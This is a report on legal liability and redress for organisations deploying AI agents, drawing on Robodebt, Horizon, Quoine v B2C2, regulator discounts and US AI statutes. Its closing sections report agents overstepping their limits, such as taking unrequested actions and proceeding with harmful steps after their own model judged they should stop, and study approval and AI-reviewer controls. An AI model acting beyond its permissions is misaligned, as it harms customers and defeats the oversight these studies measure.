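The 2021 settlement added about A$112 million. The A$1.2 billion in the headline of The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) also included refunds and debts the government had dropped. Shared equally among the people who had paid, A$112 million would have come to less than A$300 each. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and said that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

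The Royal Commission then published many thousands of documents, including many that the claimants' lawyers did not have in 2021. These supported a new claim for misfeasance in public office, which officials commit when they know, or do not care, that their actions are unlawful and will probably harm people. Two members of the class applied to appeal against the 2021 settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. Justice Beach set aside the earlier approval and approved the new settlement in June 2026.

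The government had agreed to all this, so no court found that the 2021 settlement was unfair or that any official had committed misfeasance. But a deployer that settles before the other side has seen the important documents cannot assume the matter is closed.

People can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Those from whom the government took money can receive A$1,750 without providing evidence. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had collected, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss. An assessment can lead to much more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The administrator expects to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and the assessed ones by the end of July 2028. Close relatives and others close to someone who died can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death and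 they became mentally ill as a result.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who did not register by 6 March 2026 would receive nothing, but Justice Beach later admitted people who had registered by 15 May. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the notices were sent by mail, email or text message, or to an online government inbox. Former welfare recipients had missed the original Robodebt letters sent through some of the same channels. About 125,000 people registered, fewer than a third of the 433,000 (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*).

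The government knew whose money it had taken, so it could in principle have sent all of them the fixed payment without waiting for them to register. But paying A$1,750 to each of 381,000 people would have required about A$667 million, more than the compensation fund held. Requiring registration left larger sums for the people who came forward, at the expense of those who never saw the notice. Any money left over goes back to the government.

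### The Horizon schemes

The 555 subpostmasters and others who sued the Post Office settled for £57.75 million in December 2019, but legal and funding costs took most of it. The claimants who had exposed Horizon's faults were then worse off than people who applied to the Post Office's new compensation scheme a few months later, and the government had to create another scheme for them. These are the main payments listed in *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026):

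| Scheme | Who it is for | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | People with unexplained shortfalls who were outside the court case | £1,026 million |
| Shortfall Scheme appeals | People from that scheme who contest the result | £17 million |
| Group Litigation Order scheme | The 492 court claimants without convictions | £235 million |
| Convictions schemes, now merged | People whose convictions the courts or Parliament quashed | £387 million |

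Lloyd (2026) reports in *Post Office scandal* that by October total compensation had passed £1.7 billion and 87 per cent of claims had been settled.

The Shortfall Scheme received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and another 12,192 afterwards. If the Post Office had refused late claims, it would have turned away five in six. British compensation schemes often miss eligible people. The National Audit Office's *Government compensation schemes improve claims process but overall costs remain uncertain* found that every scheme still open had more to do to reach them.

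In Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025), Sir Wyn Williams accepted that the Post Office and ministers had meant to pay people fully, fairly and promptly, but concluded that they had too often failed. He found that the Post Office and its advisers had been "unnecessarily adversarial" in their first offers on large and difficult claims, and that this had lowered the final settlements. Some claimants who refused their first offer were later offered over £100,000 more.

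By July 2024, about 84 per cent of claimants with offers from the Post Office had accepted them, but Williams did not think this proved much. In a survey for the inquiry, 59 per cent of those who had accepted were dissatisfied with the amount, and only 15 per cent had accepted because they were satisfied. People with small claims mostly got what they asked for, but only 26 per cent of those who claimed more than £100,000 were offered the full amount. Some claimants may have asked for too much, but others probably accepted less because they were exhausted or short of money. No claimant in the scheme could get publicly funded legal advice before receiving an offer, so some did not know what losses they could include.

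The Post Office also had to value claims for harm it had caused. MPs on the Business and Trade Committee wanted it removed from the process. A board advising ministers had earlier considered removing the Post Office, merging the schemes, or having officials investigate claims instead of arguing against them. The board liked all three ideas but thought it was too late to change, because many people had already settled and others relied on the existing rules. A deployer therefore needs to choose an independent decision-maker before it opens a scheme. Williams recommended a permanent public body to run such schemes in future, and the government promised to consider it.

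### What "full and fair" means

Ministers and the Post Office had promised "full and fair" redress for years without a common definition. Williams proposed that "full" should mean the top end of the range a judge in England and Wales could award on the same facts. "Fair" would let assessors depart from strict legal rules when justice required it, for instance by accepting a claimant's explanation for missing documents. He doubted that it was fair to cut a claim by an arbitrary percentage because documents no longer existed, especially as the Post Office had seized or destroyed some of them.

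The government accepted the recommendation and published a definition in the Department for Business and Trade's *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (October 2025). It promises claimants at least as much as a court would award and says they need not prove their losses under strict legal principles. But the government asks assessors to take "a generous approach" within the range, whereas Williams had said "top end". Assessors could easily disagree about what is generous, and Williams had wanted a definition mainly to prevent such differences.

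A private company would not normally owe this much. The Horizon standard is a promise by a government that owns the Post Office, whereas a court awards the figure it considers right, which may not be the top of the range. The principle of giving people the benefit of the doubt when evidence is missing applies more widely. A deployer that has deleted its agent's logs is in a poor position to demand that the customer produce them.

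### Fixed offers or individual assessment

In the Shortfall Scheme, claimants can accept a fixed £75,000 or ask for an assessment. More than 9,300 people have taken the fixed sum, at a cost of about £704 million. The fixed offer is quick, requires little evidence and leaves assessors free to work on larger claims. When the Post Office introduced it, 1,800 people who had already settled for less, almost three quarters of everyone who had settled, became eligible for top-ups. Many of them must have been either underpaid at first or overpaid by the top-up, and Williams suspected that overpayment was more common. He also feared that the growing bill for fixed sums would make officials less willing to pay the people with the largest losses.

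Until October 2025, anyone who chose an assessment gave up the fixed sum for good. Suppose a woman thinks an assessor is equally likely to award her £100,000 or £40,000. Her average outcome is

0.5 × 100,000 + 0.5 × 40,000 = £70,000

and she will probably take the £75,000, even if she really lost £100,000. If she can go back to the fixed sum after a low offer, her average outcome becomes

0.5 × 100,000 + 0.5 × 75,000 = £87,500

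and she has every reason to ask for an assessment. MPs wanted this protection for all claimants, to remove what they called the "fear factor". The Post Office objected that nobody would then have a reason to accept the fixed sum early, and that the delays it was meant to cure would return.

Both arguments are sound, and Williams chose a compromise that lets claimants return to the fixed sum within three months of their first assessed offer. He thought few people faced a difficult choice, since someone with a small loss would take the fixed sum anyway and someone with a very large loss would not. The government agreed.

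The government was less accommodating about legal advice. Williams called it "unconscionable" that Shortfall Scheme claimants could not get funded advice before choosing whether to take the fixed sum, although claimants in the other schemes could. In the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025), the government "broadly" accepted his recommendation but offered the advice to people seeking permission to appeal after taking the fixed sum. It argued that lawyers could not handle so many new clients before the scheme closed, and that its plan would also help people who had already settled. Both points may be true, but claimants still had to make the original choice without funded advice.

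Assessing claims also costs money. By the end of June 2026, the government and the Post Office had spent £126.1 million on lawyers to run the schemes, not counting the claimants' own lawyers, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). These legal costs were equivalent to 9 per cent of the redress paid under the Shortfall Scheme, which had many simple claims, and 26 per cent under the first convictions scheme, which had far fewer.

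### *Quoine v B2C2* and the risk of reversing an error

Reversing an error can also take something away from a person who has a right to keep it. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, made this mistake in April 2017. One of its programs normally posted many of the offers on its market. When the program lost its outside price data, it stopped posting them, leaving few offers. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed ether had too little collateral for their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at whatever price was available.

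The available price came from B2C2, a trading company. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program had too few offers to calculate a price. The usual rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, instead of about 12 bitcoin at the usual rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades without asking B2C2.

Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was irreversible, so Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the exchange had broken its contract by reversing the trades. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. Since nobody at B2C2 was involved when the programs traded, the majority considered what the programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 and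 had not set out to exploit other people's errors. The majority also thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought it unrealistic to ask what a programmer knew, because the programmer could not have known the circumstances in which the program would later trade. He considered it obvious that a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have recognized a serious system error. The majority's approach, however, gives traders more certainty that a completed sale will stand.

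A deployer can reserve the power to cancel transactions made through obvious errors, and define in advance which errors count. After Knight Capital's accident in 2012, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30 per cent, and Knight had to bear its losses on the others. Without such a power, the deployer can ask the other party to agree to a cancellation, or leave the transaction in place and compensate whoever lost by it. Even a correction meant as a favour may need consent. If an insurance company cancels a policy by mistake, for example, the customer may have bought another and not want the old one back.

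### Disclosure and early offers in hospitals

Companies often fear that admitting an error will invite claims. The best evidence on this comes from American hospitals. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began to look for its own medical errors, tell patients what it found, and offer compensation when its care was at fault. It continued to defend care it considered reasonable.

Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared the periods before and after the programme was fully running:

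| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The average monthly cost of liability, adjusted for the number of patients, fell by about 59 per cent. The programme may account for only part of this fall, because malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years and the study had no comparison hospitals.

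*Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2018), a later study by several of the same researchers, did include comparison hospitals. It followed four hospitals in Massachusetts. New claims and legal defence costs improved relative to earlier trends at some of them, other measures did not change significantly, and none of the four did worse. These results support the conclusion that hospitals can be open about errors without paying more overall, which is more modest than what Michigan's figures suggest.

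Apologizing without offering money may work less well. Many American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws did not reduce the risk of a lawsuit, and that doctors who did not perform surgery were more likely to be sued after the laws passed. The apologies may have alerted some patients to errors they had not suspected.

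That possibility matters more for software because a customer whom an agent has overcharged by £5 may never notice, whereas a patient usually knows that an operation went badly. A company that writes to 50,000 such customers will almost certainly pay more than one that waits for complaints. The hospital results therefore do not guarantee that telling customers will save the company money, though doing so may help it avoid a larger claim or penalty if the error comes out later.

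Michigan's hospitals also employed their doctors and insured themselves, so one organization could investigate, apologize and pay. When six hospitals and clinics in Washington State tried a similar programme with a separate insurer, distrust and poor coordination prevented them from making it work. A deployer whose agent runs on another company's model could have the same problems, and the deployer's insurance policy may forbid it to admit liability without the insurer's consent.

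Lower costs do not prove that patients received enough. Michigan's compensation payments fell by about as much as its total costs, and the study did not measure whether each patient's payment covered the harm. Horizon's claimants accepted many early offers that they thought were too low. A deployer can reduce the risk of underpayment by refunding the sum it knows it took, explaining how it calculated that sum, and not requiring the customer to give up claims for further losses in return.

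## What courts and regulators reward

If a deployer has been careful, a court may find no breach, and a regulator or prosecutor may seek a smaller penalty or take no action. A statute may also give the deployer a defence to certain claims, or direct courts to presume that it took reasonable care.

A Georgia court found no breach in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Walters sued for defamation, which required him to prove at least negligence. The court ruled for OpenAI before trial, partly because the company had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them, and partly because Walters had no evidence that a reasonable company would have done more. His claim also failed on other grounds, so the ruling is weak evidence of how much care is enough. Still,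 OpenAI had precautions to describe to the court, unlike Air Canada in *Moffatt*.

### Why careful deployers rarely appear in published cases

Few careful deployers appear in published decisions, so it is hard to tell what protected them. If an agent's spending cap blocks a bad payment, nobody has a claim, and few customers will sue a company that refunds them within a week. Regulators have limited staff and tend to pursue serious failures, and many of their cases end in settlements.

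Suppose that 16 of 20 companies fined for software failures had never rehearsed their stop controls. It is tempting to conclude that rehearsing protects a company from fines. But if 80 per cent of all companies never rehearse, the fined companies are no different from the rest. If only 30 per cent never rehearse, companies that skip rehearsals are about nine times as likely to be fined:

(0.8 ÷ 0.3) ÷ (0.2 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 9.3

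Both calculations use the same 20 cases. Their results differ because of companies that no regulator has written about, and nobody publishes a count of those. Even the second calculation would not prove that rehearsals were the cause, because companies that rehearse may be careful in other ways.

Rules that promise a benefit in advance are easier to study, since a deployer can read what it has to do.

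### Cooperation credit from American authorities

Cooperation credit is a lighter sanction for an organization that reported a problem, helped investigators or repaired the damage. The SEC's policy dates from a 2001 report about Seaboard, a company with accounting errors at one of its subsidiaries. Seaboard had promptly investigated and disclosed the errors, dismissed the employee responsible and two supervisors, and strengthened its financial reporting. It also cooperated fully, without using legal privilege to withhold documents. The SEC took no action against the company and published the criteria it would apply in later cases. The SEC groups them under four headings:

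- self-policing, which includes having effective compliance procedures before anything goes wrong;
- self-reporting, which means investigating thoroughly and disclosing the results promptly and completely;
- remediation, such as disciplining those responsible and improving controls;
- cooperation with the authorities.

Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said in a speech (SEC, 2024) that the best cooperation starts "well before the SEC gets involved". A deployer that doesn't think about logs and controls until a subpoena arrives has already lost some of the credit it could have received for cooperating.

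The reward is uncertain, however. The SEC may take no action, reduce the charges or seek lighter sanctions, but it may also bring a full case against a company that has met every criterion. When it settled with Knight Capital for $12 million, it said it had considered the firm's repairs and cooperation, but did not say how much they had lowered the penalty. Comparing Knight with Merrill Lynch, which paid $12.5 million, does not reveal the size of the reduction, because the two firms' failures differed in too many ways.

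The Justice Department publishes the questions federal prosecutors ask about a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge the company and what penalty to seek. It added questions about AI in September 2024. Prosecutors may ask whether the company has assessed the risks of the AI it uses, what controls keep the AI to its intended purposes, and what standard of human decision-making the company compares it with. They may also ask how the company tests and monitors the AI, how quickly it could detect and correct bad decisions, and whether it has trained its employees.

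These questions concern crime, and most software accidents are not crimes. But a company's response can turn an accident into a criminal matter, as happened when Cruise filed a false report.

### British settlement discounts

Britain's two main financial regulators, the FCA and the PRA, state the value of an early settlement precisely. Citigroup's two fines for its mistaken basket of shares came to about £61.7 million after a 30 per cent discount. The undiscounted total would have been

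61.7 ÷ 0.7 ≈ £88.1 million

so settling saved the firm about £26.4 million. TSB saved £20.85 million in the same way.

Firms get the discount for agreeing to settle, not for taking care, so a firm that has repaired nothing could still get the full 30 per cent. Regulators consider repairs and cooperation earlier, as mitigating factors. Suppose that a penalty starts at £50 million and good repairs reduce it by 10 per cent, to £45 million. A 30 per cent discount then reduces it to £31.5 million. The repairs have taken £5 million off the penalty and settling has taken off £13.5 million.

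Since January 2024 the PRA has offered discounts on fines of up to 50 per cent to firms that give it a full early account of what happened and make early admissions, so more of the discount now depends on how open a firm is.

Large discounts have a drawback for everyone else, because they discourage firms from asking a tribunal what reasonable care required. Suppose Citigroup had expected a tribunal either to uphold the full £88.1 million or to cancel it. Leaving aside legal costs and bad publicity, contesting the fines would have made financial sense only if the firm had a better than 30 per cent chance of winning. Many firms that think they have a reasonable but uncertain defence will settle, and no tribunal will then test the regulator's view of what they should have done.

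### Safe harbours for data security

A safe harbour protects an organization from liability, or presumes that it took care, if it followed specified practices. Ohio adopted an influential one for data security in 2018. It gives a business an affirmative defence, meaning one that the defendant has to raise and prove, to tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. Torts are civil wrongs such as negligence. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the business must show that:

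- it created, maintained and complied with a written security programme;
- the programme was designed to protect the data against anticipated threats and unauthorized access;
- the programme reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and kept up with revisions within a year;
- the programme's scale suited the size of the business, its activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.

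Ordinarily, following a framework is only evidence of reasonable care. In Ohio it can defeat the claim.

Proving conformity may be difficult, though. The law firm ZwillGen pointed out that some frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. A business must also have followed its own programme, so a claimant's lawyers can look for any occasion when it did not.

Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) compares Ohio's law with those of five other states and cites no decision applying any of them. One possible reason is that the laws deterred some people from suing, as Ohio's legislature expected its law to do. Defendants may also have found the defence too hard to prove, or settled before a court had to rule on it.

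The other states attach different conditions. Utah withdraws protection from a business that knew of a threat and did nothing. Connecticut protects businesses only from punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Tennessee protects private companies from class actions over cybersecurity unless they acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A Tennessee company can qualify without a written programme, so the law gives it little reason to do more than the minimum.

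Iowa also requires a business to spend at least as much on its security programme as its "maximum probable loss". In Quinn Emanuel's example, a company that expects $5 million in probable losses has to spend $5 million. The Hand formula would often require less. A $5 million programme that only halved the expected loss would cost twice as much as it saved.

These laws cover few of the harms that agents cause. In Ohio, a data breach means that someone gained unauthorized access to personal information and acquired it, creating a material risk of identity theft or fraud. A deployer might be able to use the defence if its agent exposes customers' card details to thieves, but not if the agent deletes customers' bookings or cancels their insurance.

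### The AI laws of Texas and Colorado

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, rewards companies that find their own violations. For private companies, it mostly prohibits intentional misconduct, such as deploying AI to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. A company whose agent accidentally overcharged customers would not normally violate it.

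Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, and only after giving the company 60 days' notice. The company can avoid the suit by correcting the violation within that time, documenting how it did so, and changing its policies to prevent another. Otherwise it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it could not.

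If a case reaches court, the Act presumes that the defendant used the reasonable care it requires, and the attorney general has to prove otherwise. The presumption may seldom matter, because most of the Act's prohibitions depend on the defendant's intent. It also doesn't help a deployer whose customer sues for ordinary negligence.

In Texas, a defendant avoids liability if it discovers a violation through testing, feedback from other people or following state agencies' guidelines. It can also rely on an internal review that discovered the violation, but only if it substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognized framework. A company that adopted the framework but never reviewed its systems would get no protection from this clause. The clause does not expressly require a company to fix what it finds, although a judge might be reluctant to protect one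 that left a known violation in place.

Judges will probably have few chances to settle such questions, because only one official can sue and most companies can end the matter within 60 days.

Colorado passed a law offering a broader reward, then repealed it. Its 2024 AI Act would have required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. A deployer could have demonstrated that care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the repeal on 14 May 2026, before the Act was due to take effect on 30 June, so no court decided whether a deployer's programme was good enough.

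Colorado's replacement for its AI Act, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new law drops the duty of care, the annual impact assessments, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences. Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement* says deployers will instead have to explain adverse decisions and offer meaningful human review on request. They will also have disclosure and record-keeping duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

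A company that had built a risk programme for Colorado has therefore lost the special legal benefit it expected. It could still offer the programme as evidence of care in a negligence case.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section creates no new defence, but defendants can still present other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability.

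If a clinic's agent cancels a patient's appointment without being asked and her illness gets worse, the clinic cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It can argue that it tested the agent properly, that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation, or that the delay made no difference to her health. If she sues for negligence, she must still prove that the clinic was careless, so the law does not create strict liability.

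Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may be hard to apply when a defendant argues that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, because that argument depends partly on the agent's autonomy. The statute permits evidence about foreseeability, so a court would probably hear the argument. But the defendant would have to explain why a reasonable deployer would not have anticipated that kind of harm. The agent's autonomy alone would not be enough, so at least in California, a deployer gains no legal protection by giving an agent more freedom.

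### Later repairs as evidence

A company that adds a safeguard after an accident may fear that claimants will use it as evidence of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence reduces this risk in American federal courts. Under the rule, claimants cannot prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning by pointing to later measures that would have made the harm less likely (Counsel Stack, *Federal Rules of Evidence*). Most states have evidence codes modelled on the federal rules, with some variations, as McQuillan (2023) notes in *Limiting Limited Liability*.

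The rule encourages companies to make repairs. It also exists because a repair is often weak evidence of earlier carelessness, since people learn from accidents they could not reasonably have predicted. In an English railway case of 1869, Baron Bramwell rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

Despite this protection, a court may admit a later repair for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. If a company in that position claimed at trial that such a delay had been impossible, the claimant could point out that the company had since introduced one. A defendant is safer admitting that the precaution was feasible and arguing about whether reasonable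 care required it.

According to a 1997 committee note reproduced in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), the rule covers only changes made after the event that caused the harm. Suppose an insurer's agent wrongly cancels one customer's policy in March and another customer's car policy in June. In April, the insurer starts requiring approval for cancellations of home insurance but not car insurance. The March customer cannot use the April change to prove negligence, but the June customer can, because the change came before her harm and suggests that the insurer knew about the danger. A deployer that fixes a fault in one place therefore has a legal reason to look for it everywhere else.

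Courts disagree about whether a repair must be connected to the claimant's injury for evidence of it to be excluded. McQuillan compares two cases about medical products. In *Chlopek*, an appeal court excluded evidence of a new warning label on a cooling device and held that the manufacturer's reason for changing the label was irrelevant. In *In re Davol*, a trial judge required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure, because otherwise the rule would have "no logical limit". McQuillan prefers the *Davol* approach. Such disputes could be common with agents, because deployers change models and instructions for many reasons. A routine update that happened to make an accident less likely could be kept from the jury under *Chlopek* but might be admitted under *Davol*.

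### Privilege over incident reports

Rule 407 protects a repair but not necessarily the report that recommended it, particularly if the report also lists repairs that the company never made. Companies often try to keep such reports confidential by having lawyers run the investigation. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to seek or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare for expected litigation.

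*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how Capital One, an American bank, tried to use these protections. In 2019 someone stole the personal data of about 100 million of its customers. The day after discovering the theft, Capital One hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The bank and its lawyers then hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report covered the sequence of events, the controls that had failed and the repairs it recommended. The report went first to the lawyers, who passed it to the bank's legal department, its directors and some technical employees.

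In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report on the data theft to the customers who were suing the bank. Capital One had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the lawsuit. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant before the theft, and it had shared the report with managers and technical staff, which suggested that the report served ordinary business purposes. The court's reasoning gave companies a legal incentive to withhold such reports from the staff who need them to improve security.

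Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 to find out how companies had responded to this and similar rulings. Of the 23 lawyers they interviewed, about half normally told investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One lawyer said that the share of cases in which they got a written report had fallen from about three quarters to about one quarter. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than 5 per cent of the time, because it would have to record "all the screw ups".

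When lawyers did want a report, they often edited it heavily. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. Another said that if a report recommended nine repairs and the client made only three, a later claimant could point to the other six. Lawyers were also more willing to ask for a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst incidents were the least likely to be written up.

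Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice was enough. The investigators were less confident, and said that complicated recommendations were hard to explain aloud, that employees left and took the knowledge with them, and that lawyers sometimes passed on technical advice incorrectly.

Interviews cannot establish how common these practices are, and the lawyers who agreed to talk may not have been typical. But they had little reason to invent habits that make their own profession look bad. Schwarcz and colleagues also found that confidentiality worries affected security work much less before an incident than after one, even though privilege rarely covers the earlier work. Most interviewees thought preventing a breach was worth the risk of creating damaging documents. A deployer should therefore be sceptical of advice to avoid writing down test results.

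Avoiding a report may also protect a company less than it hopes. Attorney-client privilege covers communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, and claimants can usually obtain logs. Having no analysis could even hurt a company that deployed an agent, because the failure may be hard to reproduce once the supplier has retired the model. The company would then have to defend itself using logs that nobody had explained soon after the failure.

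Privilege can also conflict with cooperation credit. Seaboard earned credit partly by not asserting privilege, but American courts disagree about whether a company that gives a regulator a privileged document can still withhold it from private claimants. One way to manage the conflict is to write two documents. Engineers can write a factual account of what the agent did, which controls failed and what needs to change, assuming that a court will eventually read it. Lawyers can write separate advice about liability and keep it confidential. *In re Capital One* shows the risk of using one document for both purposes.

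Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting a company's response to an incident whether or not lawyers were involved, and adding a rule of evidence modelled on Rule 407. In return, companies would have to preserve and disclose specified technical evidence, so that claimants and regulators could still find out what happened. The disclosure requirement is essential to the proposal, because protecting reports without it would help careless companies as much as careful ones. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* also argues that legal advice should not be the reason for investigating a breach.

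### Practices and cases

Cases about missing precautions greatly outnumber cases in which courts or regulators clearly rewarded a precaution, as expected given the selection problem. Some entries below rest on settlements or unproven allegations.

| Practice | Where its absence counted | What happened where the organization had it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sign-off | Robodebt: the government conceded that it had acted unlawfully and refunded about A$751 million | Robodebt: an internal opinion supporting averaging did not make the debts lawful |
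| Testing | TSB: two regulators fined it a total of £48.65 million. CrowdStrike: a judge let Delta's claim of gross negligence proceed | *Walters*: OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped it defeat the claim |
| Limits | Knight and Merrill Lynch: each paid the SEC at least $12 million | Citigroup: hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders, but regulators fined it over the gaps in its controls |
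| Human review | Rite Aid: the FTC alleged that staff lacked training and that the company did not track false alerts | Uber: prosecutors charged the inattentive operator but not the company |
| Documentation | *Moffatt*: Air Canada offered no explanation of the chatbot's error and lost | Capital One: a court ordered it to give claimants its incident report |
| Reporting | Cruise: an incomplete report led to a federal criminal charge | Seaboard: the SEC took no action against the company |
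| Redress | *Moffatt*: Air Canada refused a partial refund, and the tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02 | TSB: it paid customers £32.7 million, and regulators still fined it |

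## Whether the rewarded practices reduce harm

A practice can protect a company in court without protecting its customers. TSB's managers repeatedly signed attestations that their areas were ready, and the bank still launched a faulty platform. Determining whether a practice prevents harm requires comparing outcomes with and without it.

### What good evidence would look like

The most useful figure is a rate: the number of harmful actions divided by the number of actions the agent could have got wrong. Suppose company A has staff approve its agent's payments and makes four bad payments in a year. Company B has no approval step and makes one. A looks worse until the totals come in. A made 2 million payments and B made 100,000, so the rates are

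A: 4 ÷ 2,000,000 = 2 per million

B: 1 ÷ 100,000 = 10 per million

Even this comparison could mislead, because B's single failure may have been bad luck and its payments may be riskier than A's. A better test would randomly assign one company's tasks to two versions of the same agent, one with the practice and one without. If one task in 10,000 goes seriously wrong without the practice, and the practice halves that rate, the company would need about 470,000 tasks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At 10,000 tasks a day, split evenly, that would take about three months. A small business would have to pool its records with others.

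### Public records of agent failures

Hardly anyone has published rates of this kind for deployed agents. There are only lists of incidents, and these are new. *The CASE Framework* (2026) collected 62 documented failures, 48 of them from 2025 or the first seven months of 2026.

The largest catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), records 487 events and published vulnerabilities. Among records in which a generative system acted, somebody suffered real harm in 8 per cent of those where the agent needed approval and 54 per cent of those where it was fully autonomous, which looks like strong evidence for approval steps.

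Kumar and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Security researchers usually report a flaw before it hurts anyone, whereas accidents in ordinary use become public because they hurt someone. The approval group contained only two events from ordinary use or real attacks, so harm was unlikely in almost all of its reports. The registry also doesn't count how many agents of each kind were running without trouble.

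### Experiments on permissions and approvals

Laboratory studies can provide the missing comparison, though only for simulated work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a scripted assistant through an imaginary day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Some participants were asked to approve each action. Others saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on. The rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

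| Method | Excess actions blocked | Approval requests per person | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI reviewer refers some actions | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

All seven excess actions would have gone ahead without any control, so each method helped. The rules did worst because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 excess actions they covered.

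The AI reviewer referred all seven excess actions, along with three necessary ones, so every failure in that group came from a person approving an excess action. Some of those approvals were reasonable. Most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport, which Yan counted as excess because nobody had asked for it. An employee with real customers might be more careful than the participants were, or more tired. Participants felt equally in control whichever method they used, which is a good reason not to judge a safeguard by whether its users feel safe.

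*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Researchers showed each model a screen from a harmful task, asked it whether to stop or proceed, and compared the answer with what the model did as an agent. Across five set-ups, agents took the harmful step in 16 to 68 per cent of the runs where the same model had said to stop, and in 75 to 95 per cent of those where it had said to proceed.

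If every "stop" answer had blocked the action, a separate review step would have prevented between 53 and 88 per cent of the harmful steps, depending on the set-up. This is a rough estimate inferred from the counts, because nobody connected the reviewer to the agent, and it leaves out any harmless work the reviewer would also have stopped.

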